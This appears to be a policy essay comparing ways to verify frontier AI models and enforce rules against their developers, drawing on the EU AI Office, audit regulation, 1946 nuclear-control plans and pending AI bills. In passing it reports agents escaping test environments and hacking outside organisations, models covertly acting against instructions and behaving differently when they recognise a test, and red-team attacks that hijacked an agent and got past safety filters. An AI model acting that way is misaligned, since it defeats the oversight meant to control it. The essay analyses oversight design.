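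By then the office faced a harder case. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

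In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, and more than four after OpenAI's disclosure, the office was still on the first step in its most prominent case.

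Part of the delay may be legal. The AI Act mostly regulates products on the market, and these agents escaped during testing. Withdrawing a model from the market is also poorly suited to one that was never released. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission said that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, saw no consensus on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act, said the rules do not cover research, testing or development.

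Days before the Commission's AI Act enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to its leaders that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Touzet did not want regulators to wait for a major incident before looking at the few companies with the most capable models.

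A second letter, which Uuk summarises, reached EU leaders in November. It called for the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. It also criticised the reliance on developers' own declarations for the most demanding duties, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This suggests that the EU does not yet combine strong verification with sanctions. OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. If the office depends on such reports, its chance of detection may be much lower than one half.

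The office is also small. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had proposed another 38, subject to the 2027 budget. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at only about 125 in the autumn. A legal right to a model's weights did not help much while the United States controlled their export. The same article reports that, after American export control orders, the EU needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing.

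The most serious doubt is about political will. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a high price. An EU official then admitted to The New Indian Express that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology. Benifei wants the office to have operational independence as well as more staff. At present the people who would sign a fine also have to worry about trade with the United States, so the chance of action could be low even though no finding has to be passed to another body.

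### The American audit regulator

A much older body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also combines inspection with punishment. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American audit firms had largely supervised one another through peer review. The board writes the standards for audits of listed companies, inspects the firms that carry them out, and disciplines firms and individual accountants. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of audits, often the riskier ones, and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

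The board punishes only some of what it finds. If inspectors criticise a firm's general quality controls, the criticism stays secret as long as the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. For more serious conduct, the board can impose fines, bar people from the profession or revoke a firm's registration, which the firm needs to audit listed companies. In April 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million over widespread cheating on training exams and false statements to investigators.

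A before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence of whether this improved audits, because Congress changed many other rules at the same time. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, instead compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the board, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors that the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

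*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the fact that inspections reached auditors and companies at different times to estimate their effect. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections started, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 law. Losing them may have been a further benefit, because they were worse on average than the firms that stayed.

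The results are good evidence that combining inspection with discipline works. They are weaker evidence that an inspector needs its own power to punish, because the inspected firms faced both together. In Lamoreaux's comparison, the auditors in closed countries were still formally subject to the board's discipline but were not inspected. The study is therefore mainly a warning to enforcers that cannot see what is going on, which is also the complaint in the November letter about the AI Office.

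China was among the countries that kept the board's inspectors out. It let them in during 2022, after Congress had passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. The board had the right to inspect and punish auditors, but it needed Congress to make that threat.

The PCAOB's powers have not protected it from politics either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, appoints the board's members, approves its budget and standards, and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The board's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC then cut the board's budget for 2026 and appointed mostly new members. The board has survived with its legal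 powers intact, but the SEC can change how vigorously it uses them without a new law.

### Investigator and judge

The usual objection to combining verification and enforcement is that the same body investigates a company, accuses it and decides whether it is guilty. Staff who have spent a year on a case against Larkfield will find it hard to decide that they were wrong.

Defenders have two standard answers, one of which is to separate the staff. The audit board keeps its inspectors and enforcement lawyers in different divisions, and a hearing officer makes the first decision in a contested case. The AI Office has separate teams for safety and compliance, and the Commission as a whole, not the office, imposes the fine.

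The other answer is to give developers a right to reply and to appeal. Before the Commission fines a developer, it has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read them without redactions. It can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of a larger fine should discourage appeals made only to gain time.

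These safeguards work better for fines than for blocked releases. If Larkfield wins in court after two years, it can get its money back, but not two years of lost sales of a model that is by then obsolete. An interim ban also comes when the Commission has heard least from the developer. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for a block than for a fine, or to provide a very fast appeal.

American law also limits how a regulator can impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury trial. An American AI regulator with the power to fine might therefore have to prove some of its cases in an ordinary court, even if Congress had authorized it to decide them itself.

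An appeal also doesn't help a person harmed by Wren if the body never brings a case, because only a company that has been fined, such as Larkfield, has a fine to challenge. The EU rules help a little. If proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on someone else's model, the Commission must hear that company before it drops the case.

Separating the staff also weakens the original argument. If the testers have to persuade a different division to open a case, there is still a handover, but within one agency. It should be easier than a handover between agencies, since both divisions answer to the same head, who can see the finding and cannot blame another agency for ignoring it.

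## The case for giving the verifier operational work

People who want to give a verification body operational work fear that if it only inspects and punishes, it will fall behind the engineers it inspects and lose its best staff. The classic version of this argument is in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which advised the US State Department on how to keep countries from making atomic bombs. It is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that ordered it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it.

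The consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives of Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. All five had helped to run large technical organisations, which may partly explain the kind of body they proposed. But they began by studying inspection in some detail, and all agreed that a treaty relying on it would give no security.

### Three hundred inspectors for one plant

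A country needs much the same mines, refineries and plants for nuclear power as for bombs. If governments could run all of these and had only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to watch every stage and guess what the owners meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank, track where scientists worked and see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

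The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected. They could not search effectively for a process whose principle they did not know, and a government that found a quicker route to a bomb would hide it. The inspectorate would therefore have to do its own research.

A verifier with no operational work would struggle to hire people who could do the job well. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that policing and auditing offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Barnard and colleagues thought a purely negative job might attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, whereas airlines were hiring very good young people because air transport was growing. The comparison is plausible, but it was the only evidence they gave.

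### An authority that would own the mines

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN agency that would do all the dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive materials for medicine and running some types of power reactor.

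Ownership would change what inspectors had to look for. When countries have their own mines, an inspector must work out whether a legal mine is secretly supplying a weapons programme. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The Authority could also make its own operations easy to check. It might leave a deposit unmined because nobody could audit it properly, or choose a method of separating uranium because it was easier to control.

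Barnard and colleagues expected much of the inspection to happen as a by-product of this work. Geologists looking for new deposits would notice illegal mines. Engineers from the Authority's development branches would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice, so their hosts would have some reason to welcome them. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might have to convince the International Court that it had good grounds. A physicist could join the Authority to do research and inspect reactors as part of the job, which was the consultants' answer to the recruitment problem.

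But the Authority would then design reactors, supply their fuel, approve other people's designs and decide which ones were safe. One of its main safety assumptions was wrong. The consultants believed that it could "denature" reactor fuel, so that turning the fuel into a weapon would take a major technical effort. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not possible. The Authority's researchers would have been among the people best able to discover the mistake, but they would have had to tell their employer that the reactors it had licensed were dangerous.

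### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet answer

Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the official American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the operating Authority, although Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as shifting mining and refining to private industry. Its main addition was a set of penalties, which the treaty would fix in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work.

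The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto penalties. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time to debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system, including the penalties, was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy them within three months of its entry into force. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Instead of an operating authority, he proposed two committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to see that countries kept the agreement.

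The Soviet position later moved towards inspection, at least on paper. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. Stalin agreed to add permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no realistic chance of taking effect.

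The Soviet government objected to the operational part, among other things. At the Security Council meeting of 5 March 1947, Gromyko argued that an authority with such wide control could interfere in a country's whole economy (UN Security Council, *Security Council official records, 2nd year*, 1947). The Soviet Union also expected other members to outvote it in the authority. An authority that owns mines and power plants is harder to accept than one that only sends inspectors, and Gromyko's objection would have applied even if Baruch had never mentioned the veto.

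It is much less likely that dropping the operational part would have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have given the Americans valuable information before they gave up anything. Even ordinary inspectors would have needed access that the Soviet leadership regarded as a serious threat. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over the veto made little difference, because a serious violation would have broken up the agreement anyway and left other countries to threaten war. The episode shows that an operational role makes a body harder to join, but because the plan was never adopted, it doesn't show whether the work would have made better inspectors.

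### Inspectors without reactors

Governments eventually created something closer to what the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes and inspects nuclear power, but it does not own the world's dangerous plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system the agency now uses. An earlier system, designed mainly to check declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it.

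The 1946 consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspection, although few known attempts to cheat have tested the stronger system. They were right that inspectors would have trouble finding what they did not already know about. The agency dealt with this partly by accepting tips from national intelligence agencies, whose spies and satellites it could not have replaced by running reactors.

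### Mending AI models

The consultants' point about knowledge applies well to AI, where a test can go out of date within months. The operational work AI verifiers do today is much more modest than running a uranium mine. The British and American institutes often test repairs, but the developer normally writes them.

Even this much involvement can teach testers things that a single examination would not. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business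 day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to fixes.

Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes tested successive versions of the filters that block dangerous answers. One attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the filters' structure instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic thought testers found more complex weaknesses when they worked with a system over a long period. Anthropic has an interest in good relations with both institutes, but it was also admitting that they had beaten its defences.

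A tester who suggests a repair shares responsibility for it. If Wren's verifier had told Larkfield how to rebuild the filter, it would have a reason to test the new one less thoroughly.

A verifier also needs the repaired version in order to test a repair. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published with the model in April 2026, reports that the British institute found a general way around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept the institute from confirming that the final safeguards worked. An institute with engineers inside OpenAI might have noticed the problem sooner, though it would also have been less independent of the company when it ran the test.

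### Evaluators that build defences

Some evaluators also help develop fixes for the problems they find. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tests whether models secretly act against their instructions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes a project in which Apollo and OpenAI trained two models to consult written rules against such behaviour before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

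Apollo knew a lot about how models deceive their testers, which presumably helped it design the training, but Apollo also helped measure whether the training worked. The trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and Schoen and colleagues showed that this recognition itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models knew they were being tested. The researchers tested the models in situations that differed from the training and disclosed this problem themselves, which is some evidence that an evaluator can report honestly on a remedy it helped to make.

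The British institute has also worked on defences. Its researchers helped produce *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which removed texts on dangerous biology from models' training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The institute learned from the project what such filtering can and cannot do, and few outside testers would know this so well. But if a developer adopts the method, the institute will be judging a safeguard that its own staff helped to develop.

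Selling a defence adds a financial conflict of interest. Gray Swan, an American security company, supplied tests that Anthropic used to measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. It also sells Cygnal, a filter that protects AI systems from attack. Each side of the business can help the other, since new attacks show where a filter is weak. But a worrying test result may help to sell the filter, and a customer who buys it has reason to want a different company to test it.

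### One project to develop and oversee AI

The closest equivalent to the 1946 Authority would be a single international project that builds the most advanced AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists several proposals for a joint project focused on safety. The most far-reaching is probably *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), in which one secure institution would do all advanced AI development and countries would ban it everywhere else. As with uranium, inspectors would not have to decide whether somebody else's large training run was safe, because the run would be a violation in any case. The project's staff would also know what the newest systems could do, without having to ask a company for access.

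*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less centralised arrangement. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a partnership with companies, at sites with extensive security. A separate international agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and monitor whether countries kept to agreed safeguards. Countries that refused to take part could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would have some constructive work to attract staff, but it would not train the models it checked.

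Both plans depend on chips being as suitable for control as uranium. Belfield notes that only one to three companies in the world can do many of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the proposal assumes that better AI will keep needing much more computing power, and Belfield accepts that cheaper methods or training spread over many sites would weaken it. Uranium also had little commercial use in 1946, while AI companies already have customers worldwide, so an authority that took over their most advanced work would be taking over a large business.

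A joint project would also decide whether its own next model was safe to build. If it had promised its member governments a powerful system by a certain date, its safety staff would face much the same pressure as a private company's. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests ways to limit this pressure in a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and separate staff would manage it. Internal auditors would examine both, technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and Congress would give an expert board binding power over decisions such as training a new model.

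These arrangements would make it harder for a project leader to ignore bad news, but they would help less with a mistake everybody in the project shared, like the belief in denatured fuel.

### Who tests the repair

Suppose Wren's safeguards have 40 weaknesses. Larkfield's engineers know of half of them and repair those, leaving 20. A verifier with no experience of repair work also knows of half of all such weaknesses, so it finds ten of the remaining 20. Larkfield repairs those too, leaving ten.

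Now suppose the verifier knows three-quarters of all weaknesses from doing repair work. It finds 15 of the 20 that Larkfield missed, leaving five. Defenders of an operational role have this benefit in mind. But if the verifier takes over the repairs from Larkfield and then tests its own work, it fixes the 30 weaknesses it knows about, finds no more and leaves ten. The advantage of its experience disappears because only one group has looked for weaknesses.

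A second evaluator can restore it. If another group that knows half of the weaknesses tests the verifier's repairs, it finds five of the last ten. In this example, anyone can do the repairs as long as somebody else tests them. The figures assume that the two groups learned about weaknesses independently. If both had studied the same published attacks, the second group would find fewer than five, and perhaps none.

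This makes separate teams inside one verifier a weaker safeguard than they seem. If the testers learn everything they know from the repair team, they will probably miss the same things. If the two teams never talk, the testers learn little from the repair work, and that learning was the reason for combining the jobs. Barnard and colleagues wanted many of the same people to do both testing and repair. A verifier could instead move staff between the teams every year or two, so that they bring their experience with them, and forbid them to test anything they had built.

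Publication helps when outsiders can repeat the test. Schoen and colleagues could describe their method and its main weakness without doing much harm, but an institute cannot safely publish a working method for getting past a biological safeguard. It could give the details to a second evaluator in confidence. Britain and the United States have already tested some of the same models, so one institute could help with a repair and the other could test it. The second institute would need the same access as the first.

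If there were a single world project, a second evaluator would be hard to find, because nobody outside the project would have worked on a comparable system. The 1946 consultants saw a similar problem and wanted experts from outside the Authority to take part in even the dangerous work.

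## The case for dividing the tasks among linked bodies

If someone other than the repairer should test a repair, similar reasoning may apply to the other tasks. Supporters of a divided system agree that somebody has to test Wren, the hypothetical model, and somebody needs the power to stop its release. They think the two jobs interfere with each other when one body does both, partly because Larkfield, Wren's developer, will be less open with a tester that can fine it. The jobs also require different strengths. A body that blocks Wren will face lawsuits and political pressure, so it needs good lawyers and a minister willing to defend it.

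Dividing the work also makes it easier to replace a part that works badly. A government can withdraw one testing firm's licence and send its clients to another, but it can hardly close the only agency that tests, judges and repairs AI models, even if everyone agrees that its tests are poor.

### Rival investigators

Two economic models give more precise reasons for separation. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why courts listen to two partisan lawyers when they could pay one neutral investigator to look at both sides.

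Suppose a minister hires one investigator to search for evidence that Wren is dangerous and evidence that it is safe. Each search takes effort and has an even chance of finding something. The minister blocks Wren if only evidence of danger turns up, releases it if only evidence of safety turns up, and otherwise postpones the decision. The minister cannot see how hard the investigator worked, so pay can depend only on the decision.

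Offering an investigator a bonus for a clear decision will not get both searches done, because the second search does not make a clear decision more likely. One search leads to a clear decision half the time. Two searches also do so half the time, because both succeed and cancel out a quarter of the time, and both fail another quarter. A bonus for postponement is worse, since an investigator who does nothing earns it every time.

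The minister can solve this by hiring two rivals and paying one a bonus only if Wren is blocked and the other a bonus only if it is released. Each earns its bonus when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens one time in four, and neither can earn it without searching. A bonus slightly more than four times the cost of a search will make both search.

Larkfield already has a strong incentive to argue that Wren is safe. The model therefore supports having a tester who gains from finding problems and a separate official who decides between Larkfield and the tester. It gives no reason to put every task in a different body. The model also matters less if the official can check the work directly, for example by reading the test logs, and can pay for thoroughness.

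### Two regulators are harder to capture than one

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) examines regulators who secretly side with the company. Suppose hiding a flaw in Wren is worth €20 million to Larkfield, and an official would want €12 million to risk dismissal and prison. If one official sees everything, Larkfield can afford the bribe. If two officials could each expose the flaw, Larkfield would have to pay €24 million, more than hiding it is worth. In the paper's model, each regulator also knows only part of the truth about the company, so neither can tell exactly what its silence is worth, which makes a corrupt bargain harder to strike. A future job or continued access to Larkfield's models could have the same effect as a cash bribe.

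The argument works only if each official can raise the alarm alone. If the first has to send the finding through the second, Larkfield can suppress it by bribing whichever official it chooses for €12 million. Many proposals to divide AI oversight set up such a chain, in which a tester reports to an agency, which reports to a minister.

Honest officials can lose findings too. If reports have to pass through three handovers and each passes on nine serious findings in ten, only 73% of those findings reach the final body, which weakens deterrence, as the earlier example of Larkfield's fine showed. Each handover also takes time, and the receiving body needs enough experts to understand the report. Sending every report to several bodies at once loses fewer findings but duplicates more work.

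### The American bills

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft law that would divide these tasks among several bodies. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a plan in which CAISI, the American testing institute, would license private independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The IVO could refer violations to the federal attorney general and to participating state attorneys general, who could ask a court for an injunction. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, CAISI would work with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable.

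Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors then split the 269-page draft into 11 bills. The rules for the most powerful models went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. In September he was hoping for a committee hearing in November. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

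Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Only a developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have to hire one. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and measures it meant to use. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this as the bill's main strength, because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law that would soon be out of date.

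Suppose an IVO finds a weakness in Wren's safeguards that is serious but not urgent. It sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary on the same day, so Larkfield cannot hide it. Larkfield has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. Larkfield must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report, and publish a version with secrets removed.

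If the IVO thinks Wren poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend Wren's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, normally after giving Larkfield a chance to fix the problem. A final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it. Ignoring an order could cost Larkfield $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

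The bill would give IVOs a reason to find problems, as Dewatripont and Tirole would advise. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the failing, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an American group that has promoted IVOs for two years, likens their work to an independent crash test rather than an audit of a company's paperwork. However, the bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence.

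The tasks would not be completely divided. Congress would define adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the IVO's own plan would first propose how many harmful answers Wren may give under that standard. The IVO would also recommend corrections and then judge whether Larkfield's response was good enough, so it would partly be evaluating its own advice. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by ordering a second assessment to check the first.

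The Secretary, a politician, would be the only person in the federal government who could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Not even the President would have that power. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that official before acting, but can disregard the advice. An IVO with an alarming result would therefore have to persuade the Secretary, who might share the European Commission's worries about trade and industry.

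The bill does even less about dangers that are serious but not imminent. Its section on IVOs lists punishable violations, including failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access and not filing reports, but ignoring an IVO's recommendations is not among them. The Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory, and Larkfield could be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. But as the bill stands, Larkfield could answer every letter on time without fixing the weakness.

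There may also be too few customers for a healthy market in IVOs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that a government assessor could be faster than private firms built from scratch. If there were several IVOs, each would need experts on biology, cyberattacks and AI agents, but might have only one or two clients. An IVO with two clients could lose half its income if Larkfield took its business elsewhere.

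### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on private verifiers on 9 September 2026, but they leave out most of the links that the federal bill would create. Under the law on IVOs, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write procedures for suspending IVOs and criteria for recognising them. The criteria must cover their expertise, methods and independence. An IVO may accept a fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

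The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its own methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to tell them that a particular model is dangerous. If Larkfield hired an IVO and received a bad report, it could release Wren anyway. If Wren then harmed someone who sued, a court could consider the audit if it was done to the state's standards, but the audit would not settle the case.

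An early version of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, was much stronger. The attorney general would have appointed private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw the certificates of those that fell short. In court, the law would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have given companies a reason to take part, but it would also have let a private certifier weaken the legal claims of people who had no dealings with it. The legislature removed both the certificates and the presumption.

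The second law regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits in California must be on a public register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. The state agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. California will therefore be able to punish an auditor of Wren for dishonesty, but neither law lets it punish Larkfield for what an audit finds.

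### What the companies propose

Anthropic and OpenAI both support outside testing but disagree about what should follow a bad result. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft or drugs. The accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The Decoder adds that evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning them would keep companies from choosing the most lenient. Under the framework, a government agency could block a risky model.

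OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would have CAISI test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Developers would also choose and hire outside auditors. Fathom criticises the blueprint for letting CAISI set how these audits are done but not how safe a model must be.

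Amodei went further on 30 November, in an outline for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the outline's five principles. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed private firms would test it. Regulators could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Except for safety work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. An agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

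Anthropic is trying some of this itself. It plans a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, told Amodei that laws were better than blog posts, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei does want a law, but the outline proposes no values for the thresholds, which would determine how often a regulator had to stop anything.

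| Design | Who sets the goal | Who tests | Who licenses the tester | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | CAISI, with other agencies and experts | IVOs | CAISI | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress in outline, the Under Secretary in detail | IVOs | The Under Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| California's two laws | No safety level set | IVOs, if a developer hires one | A state agency | Nobody |
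| Anthropic's framework | CAISI | Independent evaluators | Government, through standards and licences | A government agency |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI for audit methods only | CAISI and auditors the developer hires | Nobody | Only the developer |
| Amodei's November outline | An expert agency, possibly CAISI | Agencies or licensed firms | Not specified | Regulators |

### Evaluators inside companies

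A tester who sees a model only shortly before release will miss what the company does with it earlier. The agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did so during testing, and companies increasingly use unreleased models for their own research. An evaluator based at Larkfield could watch this work as it happened and check, for instance, that nobody used Wren to build its successor during a waiting period.

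Amodei compares the idea to bank supervision, in which government examiners work for long periods inside the largest banks. These examiners learn a great deal, but they can come to see problems as the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision. The review, led by finance professor David Beim in 2009, found that supervisors deferred too readily to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. The examiners were public employees, and the banks could not dismiss them. A private evaluator at Larkfield would be in a weaker position if the company could end the arrangement.

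Evaluators have described this pressure to California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. They told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. As a partial remedy, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they publish. Larkfield would then find it harder to silence a critic by ending one contract, which is Laffont and Martimort's argument in practice.

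Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. A legal requirement would keep Larkfield from throwing evaluators out, but it may also make their work more superficial. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

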